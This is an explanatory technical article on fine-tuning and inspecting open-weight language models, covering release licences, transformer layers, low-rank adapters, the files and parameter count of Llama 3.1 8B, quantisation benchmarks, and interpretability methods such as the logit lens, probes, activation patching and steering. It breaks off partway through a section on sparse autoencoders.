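# Fine-tuning and inspecting open-weight language models with low-rank adapters

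## Open weights, model layers and fine-tuning

A large language model is a program that predicts the next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. What it learned in training is stored in its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers arranged in matrices. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough hardware can run the model, examine its internal numbers while it runs, and train it further, which is called fine-tuning. Fine-tuning starts from trained weights rather than random ones, so it needs a small fraction of the data and computing that the original training took. The common form that needs the fewest resources, the low-rank adapter, leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction alongside them.

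### Who can do what with a model

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, whether or not the training data and code are public. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI is stricter. According to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026), it requires developers to supply enough code, parameters and information about the training data for others to use, study, modify and share the system. Hardly any well-known releases meet this definition. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that included the required information about the training data. One exception is OLMo, from the research institute AI2, which AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* describes as shipping with its training data, training code and evaluation methods.

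The missing training data is less of a handicap for fine-tuning than for explaining a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning needs only the weights and some new examples. A researcher who finds an odd behaviour in an open-weight model can trace it through the layers but usually cannot search the training text for its source.

Open-weight licences can also carry conditions. Amazon's licence for Ergo, a model it released in December 2026, allows commercial use, modification and redistribution subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Shivam (2026), in *Amazon Ergo enters open-weight AI race with 1.1-trillion-parameter model*. The Beijing laboratory Moonshot AI grants similar rights over its Kimi K3.1 Pro, but Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* lists two conditions: a company that sells the model as a service and bills more than $20 million a year must sign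 a separate agreement, and very large products must display the model's name.

A closed model is one whose weights stay on its owner's servers. Outsiders use it through an API, an interface that accepts text and returns text. Some owners also sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads examples, the owner runs the training on its own machines, and the customer receives the name of a private version to send requests to, but not its weights. The owner decides which training methods to offer, can reject the data, and can withdraw the model. AI Central cites two Claude models that Anthropic retired from its API, which forced every application built on them to migrate or break.

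| What an outsider can do | Closed, API only | Closed, with the owner's fine-tuning service | Open weights | Open source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send text and read replies | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on their own examples | No | Yes, by the owner's methods and rules | Yes, by any method | Yes, by any method |
| Read weights and internal activations | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Keep a copy after the owner withdraws the model | No | No | Yes | Yes |
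| Study how the developer made the model | No | No | Only what the developer discloses | Yes |

An organisation that runs its own copy of an open-weight model becomes responsible for infrastructure, security, updates and compliance, as Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle* points out. Running the model themselves also lets users remove its guardrails, which Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) weighs against the benefits.

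### One token's path through a layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same internal structure. Given the text "The capital of France is", the model first looks up the last token, "is", in a table and fetches a vector, a list of perhaps 4,096 numbers. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that the model keeps at each token position. Each layer computes an update from a rescaled copy of the stream and adds it back, so after dozens of layers the vector for "is" equals the sum of its starting value and every layer's contribution. A final matrix turns that sum into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and "Paris" should score near the top.

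Each layer makes two additions. The first comes from attention, the only part of the layer that moves information between positions, and it uses four matrices:

1. The query matrix multiplies the vector at "is" and gives a query vector, *q*.
2. The key matrix multiplies the vector at every position up to and including "is" and gives each one a key vector, *k*. The dot product of *q* with a key, divided by the square root of the key's length, is that position's score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that sum to one.
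3. The value matrix gives each of those positions a value vector, *v*. The layer averages the value vectors using the shares, so a position with a share of 0.8 supplies most of the result.
4. The output matrix maps the average back to the width of the residual stream, and the layer adds it in.

The query and key matrices therefore determine which positions a token takes information from, while the value and output matrices determine what information is added to its vector. In the example, a high share on "France" would add information about France to the vector at "is". Real layers do this in many parallel "heads", each with its own slice of the four matrices.

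The second addition comes from the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on each position separately. One matrix expands the vector, typically to about four times its width. A simple non-linear function then suppresses some of the resulting numbers and passes others, and a second matrix returns the vector to its original width. Leaving out the rescaling, the block computes *h* + *W*₂ · *f*(*W*₁ · *h*), where *h* is the stream.

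The MLP holds most of a layer's parameters. With a width of 4,096, the four attention matrices hold about 67 million parameters and the two MLP matrices about 134 million. Recent designs often add a third MLP matrix and shrink the key and value matrices, and both changes further increase the MLP's share.

The largest open-weight models split the MLP block into many smaller blocks called experts, an arrangement known as a mixture of experts. A small matrix, the router, scores the experts for each token. The layer runs only the highest scorers and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Ergo has 256 experts in each layer and runs eight of them per token, plus one shared expert that always runs, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*. Only 55 billion of its 1.1 trillion parameters, or 5%, are active for any one token.

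Using only some experts for each token saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need different experts and all of them have to be in memory. Mint reports that even the most compressed version of Ergo needs at least four Nvidia GB300 processors. During fine-tuning, a training example changes only the experts that its tokens pass through, so a small dataset may leave many experts almost unchanged.

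### Rank and singular values

Every matrix in the layer takes in a vector and outputs a vector. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions it can act on.

The outer product of the vectors (1, 2) and (3, 1) multiplies every entry of the first by every entry of the second, which gives a 2-by-2 matrix with rows (3, 1) and (6, 2). The second row is twice the first, so the matrix has only one independent row, which means its rank is one.

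The matrix maps (1, 1) to (4, 8). It maps (1, −3) to (0, 0) because (1, −3) is perpendicular to (3, 1). For any input, the matrix takes the dot product with (3, 1) and multiplies (1, 2) by the result, so every output lies along (1, 2).

Singular value decomposition writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces like this one, ordered by strength:

*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v* is an input direction and each *u* is an output direction. They all have length one, and the *v*s are perpendicular to one another, as are the *u*s. The raised T turns a column into a row, so *uv*ᵀ is an outer product. The singular value σ gives the strength of each piece, and the rank is the number of non-zero singular values. The example has only one non-zero singular value, equal to the product of the two vectors' lengths, √5 × √10 = √50, or about 7.07.

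Changing the bottom-right entry from 2 to 3 makes the rows independent, so the rank becomes two. The singular values are now about 7.41 and 0.41. The second direction contributes little, and dropping it gives the closest rank-one matrix to the new one. Large matrices are often similar, with a few large singular values and many small ones.

Storing a low-rank matrix as pairs of vectors saves more numbers as the matrix gets larger. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has nearly 16.8 million entries, but if its rank is eight, it can be written as eight pairs of vectors, which take only 65,536 numbers. The change that fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix, the new weights minus the old, is a matrix of the same shape, so it has its own rank and singular values. If a rank-eight change is good enough, fine-tuning needs to train only 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 16.8 million.

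### The kinds of training

All the training described here repeats one step. The model processes some text, a formula called the loss measures how bad the result was, and an algorithm adjusts each trainable weight slightly to reduce the loss. The stages of training differ in the text and the loss they use.

In pretraining, the developer starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token across trillions of tokens of text. The resulting model has broad knowledge but tends to continue the text of a request rather than answer it.

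Supervised fine-tuning uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, but the training data consists of requests paired with good replies. It can turn a pretrained model into an assistant, or an assistant into a specialist in, say, insurance claims.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, and a human, another model or an automatic check scores them. Training then makes the tokens in high-scoring replies more likely, so the developer needs a way to score replies but doesn't need example replies for the model to copy.

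Safety training teaches a model to refuse, or handle carefully, requests that its developer judges harmful. It generally uses the two previous methods with different examples and scores, so its effects are stored in the same matrices as everything else the model has learned, and further training can change them.

Full fine-tuning is any further training in which every parameter may change. "Base weights" here means the released parameters before the adaptation under discussion. Those parameters have often been through all four stages, whereas developers often use "base" for a model that has had only pretraining.

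### The leading releases in December 2026

The most capable open-weight model at the start of December 2026 is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November. It has about 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active per token. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, leads among American open-weight models. Other leading open models include GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai and Mistral Large 4 from France. The strongest models overall remain closed. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists that month's flagships from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, as well as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max. All of these are available only through an API, although Alibaba is known for publishing its models' weights.

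Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a composite benchmark index. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Ergo was 177 days behind. These lags grow daily until somebody publishes a better model, and Kimi's was 64 days when its weights came out. Earlier models had similar lags at release, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in 2025. Raschka adds that the closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

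Other general measures give similar estimates. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months since January, or eight points on its capabilities index, which is about the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla estimated the lag at 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete.

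The gap between open and closed models looks wider in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's running list of findings, *Open-weight models*, put it at six to seven months in October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a gap of four to seven months for the earlier GLM-5.2. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most cyber-capable open-weight model at its release, but still well short of the strongest closed American models.

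The general figures may make open models look better than they are. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot have trained on, and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also mentions a possible error in the other direction, since private testers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve degraded versions. Amazon's (2026) results for Ergo fit this pattern. On DeepSWE, a common coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo both beat the closed Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. On tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which the company kept out of training, Ergo scored 65.4 and Kimi 58.6, against 85.3 for Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for Astra. Amazon ran that test itself and had an incentive to make Ergo look good, so Ergo's 20-point deficit to Opus 5.5 is more credible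 than its lead over Kimi.

The lag of three or four months applies to models that few people can run. Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, takes up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*. The same article reports that, in Mozilla's scores, the best open model that fits on one server was 10 points below the top of the index, and the best that fits on a single processor was 23 points below. A university group or a small company that wants to fine-tune a model and read its activations will mostly be working with these smaller models.

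## Loading a released model and reading its architecture

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, released in July 2024, is one of the smaller models that a university group or small company can run and fine-tune. It is far behind the current leaders but still widely used. Its page on the hosting site Hugging Face, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, shows about 1.57 million downloads in one month. Its architecture is also simple enough for a reader to count the parameters by hand.

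### The files in a release

A release is a folder of files. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files* lists a copy of the Llama 3.1 8B release, with four large weight files and twelve much smaller ones, including a licence and a usage policy.

The 779-byte configuration file determines the shape of the whole network. It is a plain list of names and values, such as `hidden_size: 4096` and `num_hidden_layers: 32`. Programs in other languages can read it too. For example, *LlamaConfig.cs*, part of the .NET source code, uses the same field names.

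The tokeniser files contain the vocabulary and the rules for splitting text into tokens. For Llama 3, Meta took about 100,000 tokens from OpenAI's tiktoken tokeniser and added 28,000 for languages other than English, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). An average token covers 3.94 characters of English, up from 3.17 in Llama 2, so the same text takes fewer tokens. Each token's number is also its row in the model's table of starting vectors, so a tokeniser from another model would select the wrong vectors.

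The chat template is a short script that comes with an assistant model's tokeniser. Developers train assistants on conversations in a fixed layout, with special tokens that mark where each speaker's turn begins and ends. The template converts a list of messages into this layout and adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the most likely continuation is a reply. Replies tend to get worse if a user skips the template or uses one from another model. Fine-tuning examples also need this layout, because the model was trained on it.

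The weight files contain named tensors, which are arrays of numbers. A tensor with two dimensions is called a matrix, and one with a single dimension is called a vector. The names follow the structure of the network, so `model.layers.0.mlp.down_proj.weight` is the last MLP matrix in the first layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 291 tensors, nine in each layer and three outside the layers. An index file lists which of the four weight files contains each tensor.

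### How a library loads the model

Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running models, includes Python code for each architecture that it supports. Hugging Face's *Loading models* describes how the library combines this code with the released files:

1. The library reads the configuration to find the architecture and its dimensions.
2. It builds an empty network in which every tensor has a name, a shape and a number format but takes up no memory for values.
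3. It opens the weight files, finds each tensor by name and copies it into place. It fills the graphics processor (GPU) first, then ordinary memory, then the disk.

The older procedure filled the network with random numbers and then overwrote them, which could require enough memory for two copies of the model. If a tensor is missing from the files or has an unexpected name, Transformers still initialises that part of the network at random and prints a warning. The model loads, but its output may be nonsense.

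Some tensors also change their names or shapes during loading. Hugging Face's *Dynamic weight loading* gives the example of two MLP matrices that the library joins into one for speed. In a mixture of experts, the library can stack the experts' separate matrices into a single three-dimensional tensor. Anyone who selects matrices by name, to read them or attach an adapter, needs the names in the loaded model, which may differ from those in the files.

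### Why safetensors replaced pickle

PyTorch, the software that Transformers runs on, traditionally saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can import and call Python functions. An attacker can therefore publish a file that appears to contain weights but runs a command, such as one that copies passwords, when someone loads it.

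Hugging Face designed the safetensors format to remove this risk. According to the specification on Docs.rs, the first eight bytes of a file give the length of a header. The header lists each tensor's name, number format, shape and position in the file, and everything after it is raw numbers. For a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix of 16-bit numbers, the header points to a stretch of 33,554,432 bytes. According to PyTorch's *Safetensors*, opening the file cannot run code because the loading program only has to copy those bytes. The format also limits the header to 100 MB, which prevents a malformed file from using up the computer's memory.

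The header also lets a program read one tensor, or part of one, without loading the rest, as Hugging Face's *Safetensors* shows. To examine a single MLP matrix from Llama 3.1 8B, a researcher can read 117 MB instead of 16 GB.

The safetensors format only prevents the weight file itself from running code, so a release that uses it can still be unsafe. Some models use an architecture that Transformers doesn't include, and loading one requires letting the library run the publisher's Python code. Hugging Face scans for malware but still advises caution, and it recommends loading a specific revision so that the publisher can't change the code after the user has checked it. A safetensors file can also contain a model trained to misbehave.

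### Counting the parameters

The configuration contains everything needed to count the parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives the main dimensions of the 8B model: 32 layers, a residual stream 4,096 wide, 32 query heads, eight key and value heads, and an MLP block 14,336 wide.

Each query head is 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 wide. Eight key heads of the same width give a key vector of 1,024 numbers, and the value vector is the same length. Four query heads share each key head and value head, an arrangement called grouped-query attention.

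The MLP block has three matrices. The gate and up matrices each expand the vector *h* to 14,336 numbers. The block applies a non-linear function *f* to the gate's output, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and uses the down matrix to return to the original width:

*W*_down · ( *f*(*W*_gate · *h*) ⊙ *W*_up · *h* )

The paper gives the vocabulary size as 128,000, but the matrices have 128,256 rows. The extra 256 rows are for special tokens, such as those that mark the start and end of a text. A configuration file on Hugging Face for a model with the same dimensions gives the larger figure and assigns the numbers 128000 and 128001 to the start and end markers. It also specifies that the input table and the output matrix are separate, whereas some small models use one matrix for both to save parameters.

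| Part | Shape | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Query and output matrices | two of 4,096 × 4,096 | 33,554,432 |
| Key and value matrices | two of 4,096 × 1,024 | 8,388,608 |
| MLP matrices | three of 4,096 × 14,336 | 176,160,768 |
| Rescaling vectors | two of 4,096 | 8,192 |
| **One layer** | | **218,112,000** |
| 32 layers | | 6,979,584,000 |
| Input table and final output matrix | two of 128,256 × 4,096 | 1,050,673,152 |
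| Final rescaling vector | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| **Whole model** | | **8,030,261,248** |

The MLP blocks hold 5.64 billion parameters, 70% of the total, as a lecture from Tsinghua University also reports. The attention matrices hold 17%, and the input table and output matrix together hold 13%. These proportions shift as models grow, because the vocabulary stays the same size while the layers get wider and more numerous. For Llama 3.1 405B, the same calculation gives 81% for the MLP blocks and 1% for the input table and output matrix.

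### Memory needed to run the model

Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1 8B as 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, for a total of 16.06 GB. PaddleNLP's sizes for the four weight files add up to 15.0 GB, which is the same amount in units of 2³⁰ bytes. The weights would take 8.03 GB at exactly eight bits each and 4.02 GB at exactly four. A graphics card with 24 GB of memory can hold the 16-bit version, and one with 8 GB can hold the 4-bit version.

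The text the model is processing also takes up memory. Each layer keeps the key and value vectors of every earlier token to avoid recomputing them. That comes to 2 × 1,024 × 32 = 65,536 numbers per token, or 131 KB at 16 bits. A conversation of 8,192 tokens needs about 1.1 GB for this cache, and the model's maximum of 131,072 tokens needs 17.2 GB, which is more than the weights. If each of the 32 query heads had its own key and value heads, the cache would be four times as large. Meta's paper gives the smaller cache and faster generation as the reasons for using eight key-value heads.

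### Rounding weights in blocks

Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which makes large models usable on smaller machines and lets people train adapters on a compressed base model. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?*, Kurt (2026) describes and tests the formats in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers.

The simplest 4-bit format, Q4_0, splits the weights into blocks of 32 and stores one scale, *s*, for each block. It divides each weight by *s* and rounds the result to a whole number from −8 to 7. When the model runs, the program multiplies this number by *s* to approximate the original weight.

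The block of four weights below shows the effect. Its largest magnitude is 0.70, and dividing that by 7 gives a scale of 0.1.

| Original weight | 0.21 | −0.70 | 0.04 | 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight divided by scale | 2.1 | −7.0 | 0.4 | 3.3 |
| Stored whole number | 2 | −7 | 0 | 3 |
| Restored weight | 0.2 | −0.7 | 0.0 | 0.3 |

Each restored weight is within 0.05, or half the scale, of its original value. If the last weight were 2.8 instead of 0.33, the scale would have to be 0.4, and the other three weights would be restored as 0.4, −0.8 and 0. One large weight reduces the precision of its whole block, so giving each small block its own scale works better than using a single scale for an entire matrix.

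Storing a 16-bit scale for every 32 weights adds half a bit per weight, and llama.cpp keeps some tensors at higher precision, so the Q4_0 file for Llama 3.1 8B is 4.65 GB rather than 4.02 GB. The newer "K" formats group weights into blocks of 256, divide these into smaller blocks, and often compress the scales.

Kurt compressed the assistant version of the model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, into 13 formats and ran five benchmarks on each. The table shows six of the resulting files, with their scores on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and MMLU (multiple-choice knowledge questions) and their average score across all five benchmarks.

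| Format | Nominal bits | File size | GSM8K | MMLU | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 16.06 GB | 77.6 | 63.5 | 69.5 |
| Q8_0 | 8 | 8.53 GB | 77.5 | 63.4 | 69.4 |
| Q5_0 | 5 | 5.59 GB | 79.1 | 63.2 | 69.9 |
| Q4_K_S | 4 | 4.68 GB | 77.3 | 62.1 | 69.2 |
| Q4_0 | 4 | 4.65 GB | 75.7 | 62.2 | 68.0 |
| Q3_K_S | 3 | 3.66 GB | 68.3 | 59.3 | 65.5 |

Eight-bit quantization barely lowered scores in these tests. The five-bit model's higher score on GSM8K is probably noise, because each GSM8K score has a standard error of more than one point. Q4_K_S cuts the file size by 71% and loses 0.3 points on average, although its 1.4-point loss on MMLU is larger than the noise on that benchmark. The nine-point drop on GSM8K at three bits is clearly too large to be noise. Smaller files also run faster. On Kurt's server, which had no GPU, Q4_K_S generated 4.65 tokens per second, compared with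 2.83 for the original.

The benchmark averages understate how much quantisation changes the model's replies. The GSM8K scores in the table use a lenient rule for finding the final number in a reply. Under a strict rule that requires the expected answer format, Kurt reports scores of 24.6 for the original, 17.3 for Q4_K_S and 37.7 for Q5_0, differences far larger than the noise. The compressed models solved about as many problems but wrote their answers differently. Researchers studying the effects of fine-tuning should therefore compare models stored in the same format, because otherwise some of the differences may come from rounding.

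These results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and mostly short tasks. Kurt cites earlier work on reasoning models that found very low precision is especially risky for problems with many steps.

### Total and active parameters

Meta's Muse Spark Open, a mixture-of-experts model released on 15 October 2026, has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). It therefore does roughly as much computation per token as an ordinary 42-billion-parameter model, but all 816 billion parameters have to be in memory. They need 1,632 GB at 16 bits, 816 GB at eight bits or 408 GB at four bits, whereas the ordinary model would need only 84 GB at 16 bits.

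A program can't load just the necessary 5% in advance, because the experts in use change from token to token. Transformers can keep the experts on disk and fetch them as needed, but this is very slow. At eight bits per parameter, the active parameters take 42 GB. A fast solid-state drive reads about 7 GB per second, so a single token could take six seconds if none of the weights it needed were already in memory.

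Meta suggests running Muse Spark Open locally on two Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each. The 16-bit weights would not fit in their combined memory of about 1 TB, so this setup needs a quantised version.

### What the files leave out

A released model's files contain very little about how the developer trained it. Meta describes the pretraining data for Llama 3.1 only as a new mix of publicly available online data of about 15 trillion tokens, with a cutoff of December 2023. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) repeats a rough breakdown that Meta disclosed for Llama 3: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. Neither description identifies individual documents.

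The folder doesn't include the training code either. Meta says that it used custom training libraries and that the 8B model took 1.46 million GPU-hours to train. Ai2 does publish the training software for its OLMo models. The latest version, announced in October in *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026), can train mixture-of-experts models with up to trillions of parameters.

Developers also save copies of the weights during training, called intermediate checkpoints, which could show when a behaviour first appeared. The Llama 3.1 8B folder has only the finished weights. Meta published the pretrained and Instruct versions separately. Both have the same architecture, and PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct Files* lists weight files of the same sizes for the Instruct version. Subtracting the pretrained weights from the Instruct weights gives the total change from Meta's later training,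 but it can't separate the effect of supervised fine-tuning from that of reinforcement learning.

Even this comparison isn't possible for many releases. *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Mistral trained the model for three extra weeks before publishing the weights, and that the extra training improved its scores in coding and cyber defence. Finding out what this training changed inside the model would require the earlier weights.

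## Inspecting weights and activations

A model's weights are the same for every text, and a single weight means little on its own. Most inspection therefore focuses on activations, the numbers a layer produces while the model processes a particular text.

### Recording and replacing activations

A forward pass is one run of a text through all of a model's layers. PyTorch lets a researcher attach a function, called a hook, to any layer. During a forward pass, PyTorch runs the hook each time the layer finishes and gives it the layer's output. The hook can save a copy of that output, which records the activation. It can also return different numbers for the later layers to use instead. A closed model's API doesn't let outsiders save or replace activations.

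Recording every activation takes a lot of storage. In Llama 3.1 8B, the residual stream after each of the 32 layers comes to 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers per token, or 262 KB at 16 bits. A million tokens would take 262 GB, so researchers usually save activations from only a few layers.

### The logit lens

A model normally converts only the last layer's vector into token scores. The logit lens applies the same conversion to the vector from an earlier layer. *VISIT* (2023) writes it in this form:

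*p*_ℓ = softmax( *W*_U · norm(*h*_ℓ) )

Here *h*_ℓ is the residual stream after layer ℓ at one position, norm is the model's final rescaling, and *W*_U is its final output matrix. For Llama 3.1 8B, the method turns 4,096 numbers into a probability for each of the 128,256 tokens. The blogger nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), the method's predictions for GPT-2 moved fairly steadily towards the final answer from layer to layer.

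The last layer's vector equals *h*_ℓ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens leaves those additions out. A token that ranks first at layer 10 may no longer be among the top tokens at the last layer. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that information later layers rely on may also never appear among the top tokens. The lens also favours some tokens over others until very late in the network, whatever the text. The tuned lens reduces this bias with a trained matrix and offset for each layer, which convert *h*_ℓ into an estimate of the final vector. Its output is closer to the model's final prediction, which makes it less suitable for studying how the intermediate guesses differ from that prediction.

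A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes at one layer affect the final vectors at the same position and all later ones, averaged over many prompts. It can therefore show words that a vector makes more likely, either as the next token or later in the reply. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it works best in the middle of a network, at roughly 38% to 92% of the depth in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Like the logit lens, it outputs single tokens, so a long word may appear only as an ambiguous fragment.

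The logit lens also works on weights. Each column of an MLP block's down matrix is a vector of 4,096 numbers that one hidden unit adds to the stream. Multiplying this vector by *W*_U shows which tokens the unit promotes directly.

### Patchscopes

A Patchscope uses the model's own ability to write text to describe one of its vectors. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, set out the procedure:

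1. Run the model on a source text and save the vector at one layer and position.
2. Write a second prompt that encourages the model to describe or repeat something, such as "cat → cat; 135 → 135; hello → hello; ?".
3. Run the model on the second prompt, but replace the vector at the question mark with the saved one.
4. Read what the model writes next.

Patchscopes can output a phrase rather than a single token. When Ghandeharioun and colleagues inspected the last token of "Alexander the Great" at successive layers, the descriptions changed from Great Britain to the Great Depression and then to Alexander. The early layers had apparently not yet combined "Great" with the words before it. Without any training data, Patchscopes clearly beat trained probes on six of the twelve kinds of facts tested and did about as well on five.

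The layers after the insertion can add facts that the inserted vector lacks. If a researcher inserts a vector for France into "The capital of X is" and the model writes "Paris", the vector may have contained only the country. The inserted vector may also be unlike anything the model normally processes at that point, which can distort the description. LatentQA avoids this mismatch by fine-tuning a second model to answer questions about activations. However, Barez and colleagues cite recent studies in which such models often inferred the original text and answered from that, so a correct answer does not show that the activation contained the information.

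### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text from an activation. To build one for true and false statements, a researcher records the activation at the end of each statement, labels it, and trains a vector *w* and a number *b* so that

*ŷ* = *g*(*w* · *h* + *b*)

is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The function *g* converts any number into a probability. The trained probe takes one activation and gives one prediction.

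A probe with enough parameters can score highly by memorising its training examples or by using features that merely correlate with the property. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, which means training the same kind of probe on randomly assigned labels. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity. A probe that scores 95% on the real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only five points, so most of its accuracy could come from the probe itself.

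Even a selective probe shows only that the information can be extracted. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, calls the disconnect between the probe and the original model a main limitation of the method. A layer may carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports a probe on Chameleon-7B, a model trained on images and text, that was 100% accurate at all 32 layers. Its accuracy therefore could not show that changing the activations had the largest effect at layer 5.

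One way to find out whether the model uses the information is to remove it. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) does this by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction:

*h̃* = *h* − ( (*h* · *w*) / (*w* · *w*) ) *w*

If *h* is (4, 3) and *w* is (1, 1), the fraction is 7/2 and the result is (0.5, −0.5), whose dot product with *w* is zero. The method then trains a new probe on what remains and repeats the subtraction, since other directions may carry the same information. If the model performs worse on the edited activations, it probably used something that the edit removed, although the edit may have damaged other information too. If performance doesn't change, the model may have a second copy of the information elsewhere.

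Inspecting the probe's weights cannot replace this test. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) broke a true/false probe down into simpler features and found that the features closest to the probe's direction were not necessarily the ones that drove the model's answers.

### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with the corresponding activations from a run on a different text. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher saves the activations from the Louvre prompt, then runs the Colosseum prompt with one MLP output replaced by the saved one. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, that MLP output carries information about the landmark. Repeating this for every layer and position shows where the information matters.

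The map shows only what differs between the two prompts. Both are English sentences about a location, so it can't show which parts of the model handle English. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would test for language instead.

The direction of the replacement also matters. Suppose the Colosseum prompt, where the model gives the answer of interest, is clean and the other is corrupted. Copying clean activations into the corrupted run tests whether a component is sufficient to restore the answer, while copying corrupted activations into the clean run tests whether it is necessary. The table shows the results of patching only component A when the answer requires both A and B, and when either one is enough.

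| The answer needs | Clean A into corrupted run | Corrupted A into clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | No effect | Breaks the answer |
| A or B | Restores the answer | No effect |

A researcher who runs only one of these tests could therefore miss an important component. Real models contain redundant parts. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup attention heads that become active when another head fails, and cite a study in which the backup compensated for about 70% of the loss.

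*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that different ways of corrupting the prompt and scoring the output in activation patching could lead to different conclusions about the same model. It also found tentative evidence that some corruptions push the model into states that normal text would not produce.

### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations while the model writes:

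*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Steering adds a direction *v*, scaled by a strength α, to the model's activations. A common way to find *v* is the difference of means, which subtracts the average activation on neutral text from the average on text that shows the behaviour. The researcher then compares the behaviour in the steered model's output with that of the unsteered model. Unlike probing, steering tests causation directly, but it shows only whether adding a direction can change the behaviour. Without steering, the model may produce the same behaviour through a different mechanism.

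Steering often fails even when a direction detects a concept well. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, explain why by measuring how much a small step along *v* changes the total probability of a concept's tokens. They show that this change is approximately a product of three numbers:

σ(*Jv*) × σ(*r*) × corr(*r*, *Jv*)

The matrix *J* converts a small change in the activation into changes in the token scores. The vector *r* has a 1 for each token that expresses the concept and a 0 for every other token. The standard deviations σ and the correlation both weight each token by its current probability.

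- Capacity, σ(*Jv*), is how much the step changes the output at all. In Llama 3.1 8B, this sensitivity was concentrated in about 47 of the 4,096 dimensions, and the dimensions varied with the text.
- Responsiveness, σ(*r*), depends on how likely the concept's tokens already are. If their total probability is *P*, it equals √(*P*(1 − *P*)), which is 0.5 when *P* is one half but only 0.01 when *P* is one in ten thousand.
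- Alignment, corr(*r*, *Jv*), is whether the step raises the scores of the concept's tokens rather than others. It can be negative, in which case steering towards a concept suppresses it.

Across four open models and 50 concepts, low capacity reduced the effect of steering by 84% and low responsiveness reduced it by 95%. Raising α can't fully compensate, because the text becomes less fluent. While the text stayed reasonably fluent, about 94.5% of the added probability went to tokens already among the top 2.5%. Shafran and Geva also trained probes restricted to the high-capacity directions. These improved median steering performance by 17% to 118%, depending on the model, and lost only 3% in detection accuracy. The directions that detect a concept and the directions that change the output therefore overlap but are not the same.

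### Sparse autoencoders

Probes and difference-of-means steering need a researcher to choose the concept in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large set of directions from unlabelled activations. It relies on the hypothesis that a model represents far more concepts than its stream has dimensions, as overlapping directions of which only a few are active at once. An SAE takes an activation *x*, computes a long list of non-negative strengths *f*, and uses them to rebuild the activation:

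*f* = σ( *W*_enc *x* + *b*_enc )

*x̂* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec

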